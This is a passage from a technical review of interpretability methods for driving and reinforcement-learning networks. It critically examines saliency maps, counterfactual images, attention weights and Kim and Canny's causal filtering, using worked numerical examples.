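Here x is the frame, x̃ᵢⱼ is the same frame blurred around position (i, j), and π is the list of scores the network gives the actions. The agents have an actor, which scores actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, so the method produces a map for each. Separate maps avoid the confusion in Carl-Lead's map. The researchers also used the maps to look for the causes of bad decisions in games the agents played poorly.

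### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows how the scene would have to change for the policy to act differently. The altered scene should stay as close to the original as possible. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates such scenes for policies that take four video frames as input.

The method first runs the policy and records its frames, its actions and a saliency map m for each step. The maps come from Eigen-CAM, which finds the dominant pattern in a convolutional layer's values. A generator network then takes the frames s, the map m and a target action a′ and produces altered frames s′. It creates new image content and a mask that determines where that content replaces the original. A second network learns to distinguish altered frames from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce realistic scenes.

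Two penalties do most to turn the result into an explanation. The first is −log π(a′ | s′), which is large when the policy is unlikely to choose the target action in the altered scene. The second is

‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁,

which adds up the changes to pixels that the saliency map scores low (⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel). Further penalties apply if the generator can't turn the altered frames back into the originals, or if it fails to predict the saliency map of the altered scene.

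Samadi and colleagues then gave the altered frames to the policy. The table shows how often policies trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms chose the target action.

| | DQN | PPO | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Roundabout | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Pong | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 46% | 57% | 48% |
| Ms Pacman | 42% | 43% | 39% |

The method worked almost every time on the highway but failed more than half the time in Ms Pacman. A high score doesn't guarantee a useful image. An older method scored 100% in Space Invaders and Ms Pacman with two of the three policies, but Samadi and colleagues found that it kept producing the same scenes.

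In one highway scene, the policy accelerated the car. The generator got the policy to slow down instead by surrounding the car with vehicles in every lane, and to move left by blocking the lanes ahead and to the right. Samadi and colleagues take these changes as evidence that the policy is rational.

The images don't fully support that conclusion. The changes they show were enough to alter the action, but adding only one of the vehicles might have been enough. In the driving scenes, the method changed between 45% and 58% of all pixels, which is less than the older methods mostly needed but hardly minimal. Because training discourages changes outside the salient regions, the generator may also leave a cue unchanged if the saliency map missed it.

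An earlier method edits a list of the surrounding vehicles' positions and speeds instead of an image. In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) train a small student network to copy the driving policy's actions from this list. They use gradients to find a small change to the list that alters the student's action, then test whether the same change alters the original policy's action. This test is essential because the student's actions may match the policy's but be based on different features of the scene. Applying gradients directly to pixels tends to produce noise that changes the network's action but means nothing to a person, whereas people can understand a change to the list, such as a vehicle being further away.

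### Testing what people read into the maps

Researchers have used saliency maps to support larger claims about reinforcement learners than the maps alone can establish. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers that cited the main types of map and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated a bright region as something the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

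Several of the claims concern driving games. According to one paper, an agent playing Enduro stopped driving once it had passed the required number of cars, because it would earn no more reward until the game's next day. The map then highlighted the flags that mark success and not the road, and the paper concluded that the agent had recognised the flags as a sign of zero return. This explanation fits the reward, but the paper includes no test of it, such as removing the flags.

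One of the three tested claims was easy to check. Researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its routes through Ms Pacman, so they added a pellet beside a familiar route. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its moves from training.

Atrey and colleagues argue that many of the claims are subjective and that some can't be tested. One paper, for instance, said that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. They recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise Y, which leads to behaviour Z. A researcher can then change X and check whether the rest of the claim still holds.

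Atrey and colleagues made these changes in the state of the game instead of in its pixels. Blurring a patch creates an image that the game could never produce, so the network's response to it may mean little. They used a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object, so they could move a brick or an enemy and let the game draw a normal frame. They tested convolutional agents in two games, using gradient maps, perturbation maps and object maps. Object maps measure how the output changes when an object is masked.

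Atrey and colleagues ran their first test on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and a gap in the wall lets the ball reach the bricks behind. Saliency maps often highlight the area around the gap, which researchers had taken as evidence that agents learn to aim for it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, the gap became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, it became more salient. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The gap's salience therefore depended on its position, which counts against the claim that the agent had learned to aim at gaps in general.

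The other tests used Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues held the score constant, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the salience of the score hardly changed.

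Finally, enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones. Atrey and colleagues measured this over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer and farther away. The table gives the correlations from both Amidar tests.

| | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward and change in the score's salience | 0.04 to 0.27 | −0.10 to −0.02 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
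| Enemy's distance and salience, during normal play | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.15 to −0.06 |
| Enemy's distance and salience, after moving the enemy | −0.06 to 0.04 | −0.13 to 0.13 | 0 |

In the perturbation maps, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were closer during normal play, as the claim predicts. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relation no longer had a consistent direction. Something else that varies during the game, such as the enemies' position in the maze, may have produced the original correlation.

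Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting what to test, but not as explanations. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on Carl-Lead in a driving simulator by removing a highlighted truck from the junction and checking whether the car still slows down.

### How much the tests count against the maps

The Breakout result refutes a claim about the agent, but the saliency map may still have been faithful. If the agent had learned to play only around gaps in certain places, an accurate map should change when the gap moves. Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned concept produces similar saliency wherever the object appears. But training on a game that always starts the same way does little to encourage learning such a concept, and they acknowledge that the agent's concepts may differ from a person's.

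The score test also partly supports the maps, because they marked the score as important and changing it did affect the agent's play. However, they didn't show which changes would do the most harm. This result supports using maps to choose experiments, but it provides weaker support for the paper's broader statement that maps can't be trusted to reflect causes. The study also covers only one type of agent in two games.

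A later paper, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), compares perturbation methods to find out which produce better maps. A good ranking can help an engineer choose a method, but it doesn't test people's interpretations of the maps, which Atrey and colleagues mainly criticized.

*SAFE-RL* provides some evidence that saliency maps help when they are followed by a test. For highway driving, Samadi and colleagues trained one version of the generator without the two saliency penalties and another with only the penalty on changes outside the salient regions. With the penalty, the generator changed 55% of pixels instead of 78%, and the altered frames produced the target action slightly more often (81%, up from 77%). The salient regions therefore contained enough to change the policy's decision. But like NVIDIA's shift test of PilotNet, the experiment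 included no other map for comparison, such as one that marks every vehicle.

### Finding plans inside the network

All the methods so far describe the policy through its inputs, outputs and rewards. Recent work has looked for plans in the network's internal values, and clearly found them in at least one case. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, so the player has to think ahead. The agent is model-free, which means its designers gave it no model of how the game responds to its moves.

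Bush and colleagues trained probes to look for concepts that a plan would require and traced how plans formed inside the network. When they altered these plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. Its planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time before a move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism of a recurrent Sokoban network in terms of its individual parts.

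These results weaken the claim that policies learned from reward are opaque. The Sokoban agent's action depended on a future that its current image did not show, yet researchers could find and change its representation of that future. Sokoban made this easier because it takes place on a small grid where every move has a predictable result, so it's fairly clear what a plan should contain. On a road, the outcome also depends on what other drivers do. And a plan shows what the agent is about to do but not which reward made that the best choice, so it would not distinguish the bus from the van.

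Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to read the car's plan and the network's predictions about surrounding vehicles, and looks for links between prediction errors and the plan. Such predictions are close to what the explanation lacks in the van example, where the car slows because another vehicle might pull out. As in Sokoban, an engineer would still have to change the prediction and see whether the braking changes too, to show that one affects the other.

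## Visual attention built into the driving network

Visual attention builds the saliency map into the driving network. For each frame, the network computes a weight for every region of the image and multiplies the region's features by that weight before using them to steer. The map shows these weights, so displaying it takes almost no extra computation. The weights also help produce the steering command, whereas most saliency maps come from a separate calculation that has no effect on the network.

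Kim and Canny adapted visual attention from image captioning. In *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), a captioning network assigns new weights to the regions of a photograph for each word it produces.

### From camera frame to turning radius

Kim and Canny's network begins with five convolutional layers like PilotNet's, which turn each frame into a 10-by-20 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. Kim and Canny left out max pooling because it discards information about position.

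Write xₜ,ᵢ for the 64 numbers in cell i of frame t. A small trained layer, f_attn, gives each cell a score based on those numbers and on the LSTM's hidden state from the previous frame. A function called softmax then converts the 200 scores into positive weights that sum to one:

αₜ,ᵢ = exp(eₜ,ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eₜ,ⱼ), with eₜ,ᵢ = f_attn(xₜ,ᵢ, hₜ₋₁).

Because the score depends on the hidden state, the same frame can produce different maps after different stretches of road.

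This is soft attention, in which every cell keeps some weight. Xu and colleagues also tried hard attention, in which the network picks one cell at random, using the weights as probabilities, and ignores the other cells' features. Kim and Canny chose the soft version because ordinary backpropagation can train it, while hard attention needs methods from reinforcement learning.

The network then multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight:

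yₜ = βₜ · flatten(αₜ,₁xₜ,₁, …, αₜ,₂₀₀xₜ,₂₀₀).

Flattening lays the 200 lists end to end, which gives 12,800 numbers. The gate βₜ is a single value between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the previous hidden state. The LSTM uses yₜ to update its own state to hₜ, and a final layer computes the inverse turning radius from both:

ûₜ = f_out(yₜ, hₜ).

The steering-wheel angle follows from

θₜ = ûₜ d_w K_s (1 + K_slip vₜ²),

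where d_w is the distance between the front and rear axles, K_s is the ratio between the turn of the steering wheel and the turn of the road wheels, K_slip allows for the tyres slipping, and vₜ is the speed.

Kim and Canny enlarge the grid of weights by a factor of eight and blur it for display. Each cell then covers a block of about 8 by 8 pixels, but its features depend on a much larger area, as in PilotNet. In this network, that area is more than 50 pixels across in a frame 80 pixels high. A block over a car may therefore be bright because of the lane marking beside the car.

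### How a cell with a small weight can dominate

This example uses four cells instead of 200, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, each cell has one feature equal to 1, the gate is fully open, and the output is a weighted sum with no contribution from memory.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| exp(score) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |
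| Attention weight | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Weight in the output layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.305 | 0.112 | 0.041 | 0.826 |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 12.11, gives the attention weights. Cell 4 supplies 64% of the output because the output layer multiplies it by 10, but a heat map of these weights would show cell 1 as by far the most important and cells 3 and 4 as equally unimportant.

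Flattening makes this possible. Since the 200 cells stay separate, the next layer has its own weights for each of them and can amplify a cell that attention has turned down. Xu and colleagues instead add the weighted features together,

z = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ,

and the later layers apply the same weights to the whole sum. In the example, every cell would then have the same output weight, and the contributions would be proportional to the attention weights. Summing doesn't make the map completely reliable, because a cell with unusually large features could still outweigh its neighbours, but the network can no longer favour a cell just because of where it is.

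Summing the features can lose position information needed for steering, because a lane marking on the left and one on the right can give the same total. Kim and Canny therefore flatten the features instead. In the preprint, they also say that this change significantly improved accuracy and refer readers to a comparison, but the section they cite does not contain one. The published version omits the claim. Neither version reports the weights of the later layers, so readers can't tell how often the network amplifies cells that look unimportant on the map.

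The attention map also doesn't show the gate's effect. The gate scales all the features together after softmax has made the weights sum to one, so the map looks the same whether the gate is at 0.9 or 0.05. At 0.05, however, the current frame has far less effect on the steering, and the car may be steering mostly from memory.

Kim and Canny argue that attention has an advantage over earlier methods because it directly identifies areas that did not affect the output, since the attention model masked them out. This is only approximately true with softmax, which computes weights from exponentials. These are never zero, so every cell keeps some weight, and later layers can restore much of the weight it has lost.

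### A penalty that equals a constant

Kim and Canny wanted the attention to cover more of the scene, so they added a penalty to the training loss:

Loss = Σₜ |uₜ − ûₜ| + λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜ,ᵢ).

The first term is the steering error, where uₜ is the human driver's inverse turning radius. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. Kim and Canny tried λ values of 0, 10 and 20.

As printed, the penalty can't influence training. The attention weights in each frame sum to one, so across T frames they sum to T. With L cells, the penalty before multiplying by λ is always L − T. Kim and Canny used 200 cells and trained on sequences of 20 frames, so it equals 180 wherever the network attends. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its gradient, and training adjusts the network's parameters using only the gradient.

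The penalty that Xu and colleagues used has a square:

λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜ,ᵢ)².

With 200 cells and 20 frames, the squared version (again without λ) equals 162 when attention is spread evenly and 560 when one cell gets all of it in every frame. It therefore pushes the network to spread out its attention, as Kim and Canny intended.

Both the preprint and the published version of Kim and Canny's paper omit the square from the formula. This is most likely a printing error, because Kim and Canny report that attention covered wider parts of the image as λ increased, and the printed formula could not have had that effect. If the code did match the printed formula, the differences between the maps came from chance variation between training runs.

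Even with the square, the penalty makes the map harder to interpret. A wide patch of attention may mean the network needs the whole area, or only that training penalised a narrower patch.

### Steering accuracy on 16 hours of video

Kim and Canny tested the network on three sets of recordings from California, totalling about 1.25 million frames. The company Comma.ai supplied about seven hours of highway and city driving by day and night. The online school Udacity supplied about eight hours, mostly on residential streets with many turns at junctions. A Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (HCE) supplied one hour of daytime highway driving. Kim and Canny removed frames where the car moved slower than one metre per second.

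They compared the attention network with two others that used the same convolutional layers. One followed these layers with fully connected ones, as in NVIDIA's design, and the other had an LSTM but no attention. The table gives the mean absolute steering error in degrees on unseen video, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Comma.ai | HCE | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 2.54 (3.19) | 1.27 (1.57) | 4.12 (4.83) |
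| LSTM, no attention | 2.58 (3.44) | 1.57 (2.27) | 4.15 (4.93) |
| Attention, λ = 0 | 2.52 (3.25) | 1.18 (1.66) | 4.15 (4.93) |
| Attention, λ = 10 | 2.56 (3.51) | 1.25 (1.79) | 4.17 (4.96) |
| Attention, λ = 20 | 2.44 (3.20) | 1.20 (1.66) | 4.19 (4.93) |

Kim and Canny conclude that attention does not reduce accuracy. The average errors support this, since the attention networks came within 0.1 degrees of the fully connected network on every dataset and were sometimes better. But Kim and Canny report only one result per network, so it is unclear whether such small differences would persist if the networks were trained again. The reported standard deviations measure only how much the error varies from frame to frame. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical at 20 frames per second, so the recordings contain much less independent evidence than the number of frames suggests.

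A bigger limitation is that the networks generalised poorly on the Udacity data. All five had errors of 0.46 to 0.49 degrees on the video they had trained on and more than 4 degrees on new video, so any small loss of accuracy from attention would be hard to detect. Kim and Canny also smoothed the recorded steering and speed, and chose the amount of smoothing that gave the lowest error on the Comma.ai test video, which probably makes the errors there slightly lower than they would be on fresh recordings.

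The result is therefore good evidence that attention causes no large loss in open-loop accuracy, but closed-loop driving was not tested. Networks trained with different values of λ also steered about equally well, even though their attention maps differed visibly. If several maps are compatible with the same driving, it is less clear what any one of them explains about the driving.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

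In 2019, language researchers debated whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the networks used an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, followed by soft attention over the words. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

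The agreement was weak. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between the attention weights and the gradients was 0.37, where 1 would mean identical word rankings. The correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradients rose to about 0.65.

This difference may arise because an LSTM's state at one word also contains information about the other words, so a large weight on that state is not necessarily a large weight on the word. Kim and Canny's cells have a milder form of the problem, because the image areas they depend on overlap heavily.

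Jain and Wallace tested the effect of changing the weights by keeping a trained network fixed and replacing only its attention. In one negative review, the word "waste" received much of the weight, which looks like a sensible reason for the verdict, but they found another set of weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. One exception was when a network had detected diabetes in a patient's hospital notes. A few words were usually decisive in these cases, and moving the attention away from them changed the result.

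Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these replacement weights did not come from any trained network. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, which leaves a lot of freedom. An average film review has about 179 words, and the network reduces them to one number, so many weightings will give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation but not the only one, so finding a second does not make the first false.

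Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own. The simplest forces the network to give every word the same weight during training. This made almost no difference on two sets of news articles. On one of them, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such data can't be used to settle the dispute, since attention explains little in a network that doesn't need it. On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute there.

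For a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's test, they trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. Its loss was

Loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where TVD measures how much the predictions of the two networks differ and KL measures how much their attention differs. Such networks exist. On film reviews one had an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by 0.41 on average, on a scale that ends at 0.69. The differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching text by text, however.

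Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights to a simpler model that considers each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights clearly worked better on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words.

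That experiment shows that the weights mark useful words, but not that the original network based its prediction on them. A list of useful words from a dictionary might also help the simple model. The two sides disagree less about faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that some tasks allow alternative attention weights, and say this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several valid explanations and that gradients are not a perfect standard.

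Later work has mostly supported a position between the two. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that larger weights tended to have larger effects, but only roughly, and that gradient-based rankings often predicted the effects better. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so whether alternative weights can be found seems to depend on the task. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to show which sentences in a legal case led to a prediction, and checks the highest-weighted ones by removing them.

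### Applying the tests to steering

These arguments also apply to Kim and Canny's network, although none of the experiments involved images or driving. The network reduces 200 cells to a single number, much as a review classifier reduces a text, and flattening gives the later layers more ways to compensate for the attention weights. Other attention maps that produce the same steering are therefore probably easy to find.

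Kim and Canny's results also come close to the equal-weights test, because they include a network that has an LSTM but no attention and is otherwise identical. On the Udacity data, the error was 4.15 degrees without attention and 4.15 to 4.19 with it. On the Comma.ai data, it was 2.58 without attention and 2.44 to 2.56 with it. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, neither dataset is a good place to look for explanations in attention. Attention clearly helped the LSTM network only on the hour of HCE driving, and there the fully connected network did almost as well without attention.

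The same numbers support Kim and Canny's claim about accuracy but weaken the case for the attention maps. The maps may still be valid, since one network may rely heavily on its attention even if another steers equally well without any. Testing whether a network relies on its attention requires interfering with the trained network, which Kim and Canny did by masking attended regions in their causal filtering step.

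### The attentional bottleneck

Kim later worked on a different remedy at the self-driving company Waymo. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) reports that adding ordinary soft attention to ChauffeurNet, a Waymo network that plans a car's path, produced vague attention maps and made the planned paths less accurate. The network attended to everything that might matter.

ChauffeurNet takes pictures of the scene from above as input instead of camera images. Other software draws these pictures from maps and sensor data. They show the lanes, speed limits, planned route, traffic lights, and nearby vehicles and people over an area of 80 by 80 metres. A convolutional network turns them into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, so each cell covers 1.6 by 1.6 metres.

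Kim and Bansal reasoned that the map would become more selective if less information could pass through the attended features. They therefore compress the whole grid into one list of numbers, z:

z = Σᵢ g([αᵢfᵢ ; vᵢ]).

Here fᵢ are the features of cell i, αᵢ is its attention weight, vᵢ is a code for its position made from sines and cosines, and g is a small network shared by all cells. The position code lets the sum retain information about where a feature came from, which Kim and Canny preserved by flattening.

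When Kim and Bansal forced the road layout through the bottleneck, either the attention maps spread out or the driving got worse. They therefore added a second branch that bypasses the bottleneck and gives the planner lane geometry and other information that doesn't compress well. The planner predicts the path one point at a time from z, the features in the second branch and its own earlier predictions.

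Kim and Bansal also changed how the network computes the attention weights. In ordinary attention, each cell's score depends only on that cell's features. They use atrous convolutions, which are filters with gaps between their weights, so that a score can depend on cells up to four steps away, or about six metres. A pedestrian running towards a crossing can then receive more attention than one standing near a wall.

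They measured how concentrated a map is by its entropy,

S(α) = −Σᵢ αᵢ log αᵢ,

which is zero when one cell has all the weight and highest when every cell has the same. The four weights in the earlier example have an entropy of 1.05, against a maximum of 1.39. Trained on about 60 days of recorded driving, the bottleneck network had much lower entropy than the network with ordinary attention. Its paths were also slightly closer to those of human drivers than the original ChauffeurNet's. The position code made the maps sharper still but the paths a little less accurate, so there was some conflict between the two goals.

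Kim and Bansal's examples show attention on stop signs, crossings, vehicles ahead and the gaps between parked cars on narrow streets. When they deleted the vehicles from one scene, attention moved from the vehicles ahead to a stop sign. The result they present is this change in the attention map. To connect the map to the driving, they would also need to show that the planned path changed when they removed the attended object and stayed the same when they removed others.

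Lower entropy makes an attention map easier to read but not more faithful. A network could concentrate its attention on one car while getting much of the information it needs through the open branch. The road picture includes stop signs and crossings as well as lanes, so if it reaches the planner through the open branch, the car could stop for a sign that the map does not highlight. Kim and Bansal found this kind of ambiguity at some junctions, where the map did not highlight the oncoming lanes. They could not tell whether the network had failed to consider those lanes or had considered them without the map showing it.

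The method is also difficult to apply to networks like Kim and Canny's, which take camera images as input. Kim and Bansal can process lanes and vehicles in separate branches because their network receives them as separate images. In a camera image, lanes and vehicles occupy neighbouring pixels, and Kim and Bansal consider it infeasible to separate them in this way.

### Attention in transformer-based driving models

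Transformers contain many attention maps. They compute a weight for every pair of input pieces, called tokens, such as two patches of an image:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d).

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes from tokens i and j, and αᵢⱼ determines how much of token j goes into the new version of token i. A transformer repeats this in several layers, usually with several sets of weights, or heads, in each. If it has six layers and eight heads per layer, each token has 48 attention maps, and an engineer has to choose one or combine them.

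*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) reports that the driving models TransFuser, InterFuser and ReasonNet all display attention weights directly to show which tokens had the most influence. This assumes that a large weight means a large influence, which Jain and Wallace questioned. Their explanation for the weak agreement in LSTMs applies here too, because after the first layer each token already contains information from others. A weight on one patch's token is therefore no longer a weight on that patch alone. Each layer also adds a token's previous value to the result, which lets information bypass the attention weights.

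Mirzaie and Rosenhahn took a different approach in their own model. It builds on TCP, a camera-based driving network whose control branch multiplies image features by attention weights computed from two recurrent states, much as Kim and Canny's network does. To explain the model, however, they use Eigen-CAM, the method that also supplied the saliency maps for *SAFE-RL*, and they change the training so that the feature maps become more distinct from one another. An extra term in the loss rewards feature maps for being active in different places:

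L_div = −Σᵢⱼ maxₗ ŝˡᵢⱼ,

where ŝˡᵢⱼ is the activity of feature map l at row i and column j, after a softmax over positions and an adjustment for the map's average strength. If three equally strong maps each concentrate on a single cell, the sum is 1 when they choose the same cell and 3 when they choose different ones.

The new term raised the average driving score on test routes in the CARLA simulator from 53 to 62 out of 100. The score combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also report better interpretability, because the saliency maps covered more of the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights in the scene. In one simulated town, the maps covered 30% of these objects' area, up from 9%.

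However, the share of the highlighted area that fell on such objects stayed at about 2%. If a map covers three times as much of the objects while that share stays the same, its highlighted area has probably grown. The maps may therefore cover more pedestrians because they highlight more of the image.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also correlated the total saliency in each frame with the steering command. The correlation was 0.12 for their model's control branch and −0.22 for TCP's, and they take the positive sign as evidence that their model attends to relevant cues. Squared, these correlations mean that saliency accounted for 1.5% of the variation in steering in their model and 5% in TCP, so the relation was weaker in their supposedly more interpretable model. For the steering derived from the planned path, saliency accounted for more of the variation in their model (3.5%) than in TCP (0.4%), but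 both figures are very small. The steering command runs from −1 to 1, so if they kept its sign, a positive correlation would mean only that saliency tended to be higher when the car steered towards one side.

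## Masking attended regions to test which ones change the steering

An attention layer has to let through anything that might matter, such as foliage that could turn out to be a road sign. Kim and Canny use causal filtering to find the highlighted regions that have no effect on the steering and remove them from the attention map.

### The procedure

Causal filtering first turns the 200 attention weights for each frame into a few separate regions, then tests each one:

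1. Enlarge the grid of weights by a factor of eight, to the size of the frame, and blur it.
2. Draw 500 points at random from the enlarged map, so that brighter areas receive more points. Record the row, column and frame number of each point.
3. Group the points with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins points lying close together and sets isolated ones aside as noise.
4. In each frame, draw the convex hull around each group. This is the outline that a rubber band would make if it were stretched around the points.
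5. Set every pixel inside one hull to zero and run the network on the altered frame.
6. Keep the region if the prediction is now further from what the human driver did. Otherwise remove it from the map.

DBSCAN needs a radius and a minimum number of points, but not the number of groups. Points on the same car in successive frames can form a single group because the frame number counts as a coordinate.

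The comparison in the last step can be written as

E(c) = |u − û(x_c)| − |u − û(x)|,

where u is the human driver's steering, x is the original frame, x_c is the frame with region c blanked, and û is the network's output. The filter keeps region c if E(c) is greater than some threshold τ.

Filtering can remove regions from the attention map but can't add any. A cell with 0.2% of the attention receives one point out of 500 on average. DBSCAN will probably treat that point as noise, and the filter then never tests the cell, even if the later layers amplify it. The hulls also only roughly match the shape of what they cover. The hull around a curved lane marking, for example, includes the asphalt on the inside of the bend.

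### More than half the regions were spurious

Kim and Canny classified 62% of the attended regions in the Comma.ai recordings as spurious, and 58% in the Hyundai (HCE) recordings. They also show filtered maps for the Udacity recordings but give no percentage.

If these figures are right, most bright regions on the unfiltered map are not reasons for the steering. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites this result and another difficulty, which is that the highlighted blobs have no definite shape and don't match particular objects in the scene.

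The percentages are fractions of the number of regions, regardless of how much attention each region has. Suppose a frame has one region with 80% of the attention and four with 5% each. If only the four small regions fail the test, the filter discards 80% of the regions but only 20% of the attention.

The experiment also lacks a control. On the Comma.ai data, 38% of attended regions passed the test, but Kim and Canny do not report how many patches of the same size would have passed in places the network hardly attended to. Attention would be a useful guide to what affects the steering if that figure were 10%, but almost no help if it were 35%.

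### What the paper leaves open

Neither the preprint nor the published version of Kim and Canny's paper gives the threshold τ, DBSCAN's radius or its minimum number of points. The conclusion of both versions says that filtering removes features that do not "significantly" affect the output, without defining the word. To repeat the experiment, a reader would have to look for these values in the code promised in both versions, or in Kim's dissertation, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, whose third chapter covers the same method.

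The threshold can greatly change the result. Suppose blanking five regions one at a time raises the error by 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 3 degrees. With a threshold of 0.2 degrees, 20% of the regions count as spurious, and with a threshold of 1 degree, 60% do. A threshold of zero would be worse, because blanking an irrelevant region still changes the output slightly and is about as likely to raise the error as to lower it, so roughly half of the irrelevant regions would count as relevant.

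Both versions also describe the masking in two ways. Kim and Canny write in the introduction that they set a region's attention weights to zero, but in the method section that they set its pixels to zero. These interventions can move the steering in opposite directions.

The earlier example with four cells illustrates this. Their scores were 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the output layer multiplied the fourth cell by 10 and the others by 0.5. We can remove the first cell in each of the two ways. We assume that blanking its pixels reduces its feature and its score to zero and does not change the other cells' features.

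| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention weights | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1.28 |
| After zeroing cell 1's weight | 0 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.98 |
| After blanking cell 1's pixels | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 2.07 |

Zeroing cell 1's weight removes only that cell's contribution. Blanking its pixels changes the scores, and since softmax makes the weights sum to one, the attention that cell 1 loses goes to the other cells. Cell 4 then contributes more than twice as much as before, although its part of the image is unchanged.

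In a real network, the image areas that neighbouring cells depend on overlap, so information about a car also reaches the cells around it. Zeroing the attention weights over the car leaves that information in the surrounding cells, while blanking the car's pixels removes it from every cell.

Kim and Canny most likely blanked pixels. The method section and its illustrations indicate this, and the published version says they might try masking the convolutional features in future. Masking features would be faster because the convolutional layers would run only once per frame, rather than again for each region. However, they were concerned that the coarse grid would make it hard to separate one attended object, such as a car, from another.

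Kim and Canny measure each region's effect in each frame, but they do not specify whether they also blank the region in earlier frames. Blanking an object only in the latest frame might change the steering little, because the LSTM retains information about the object from earlier frames, as with the pedestrian behind the van.

### Two regions that carry the same cue

Even with every detail settled, blanking one region at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose a road bends to the left, and either lane marking is enough to show how sharply. The network steers by

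û = 4 × max(L, R),

where L is 1 if the left marking is visible and 0 if not, and R is the same for the right marking. The human driver steered 4 degrees.

| Blanked | Steering (degrees) | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – |
| Left marking | 4 | 0 |
| Right marking | 4 | 0 |
| Both markings | 0 | 4 |

The filter discards both markings as spurious, even though the network steers only by them. This is a serious problem for driving because roads have many redundant cues. Lane markings come in pairs, kerbs run alongside them, and the vehicle ahead usually follows the same curve. Some of the regions that Kim and Canny discarded may have been redundant rather than irrelevant, and their percentages don't distinguish between the two.

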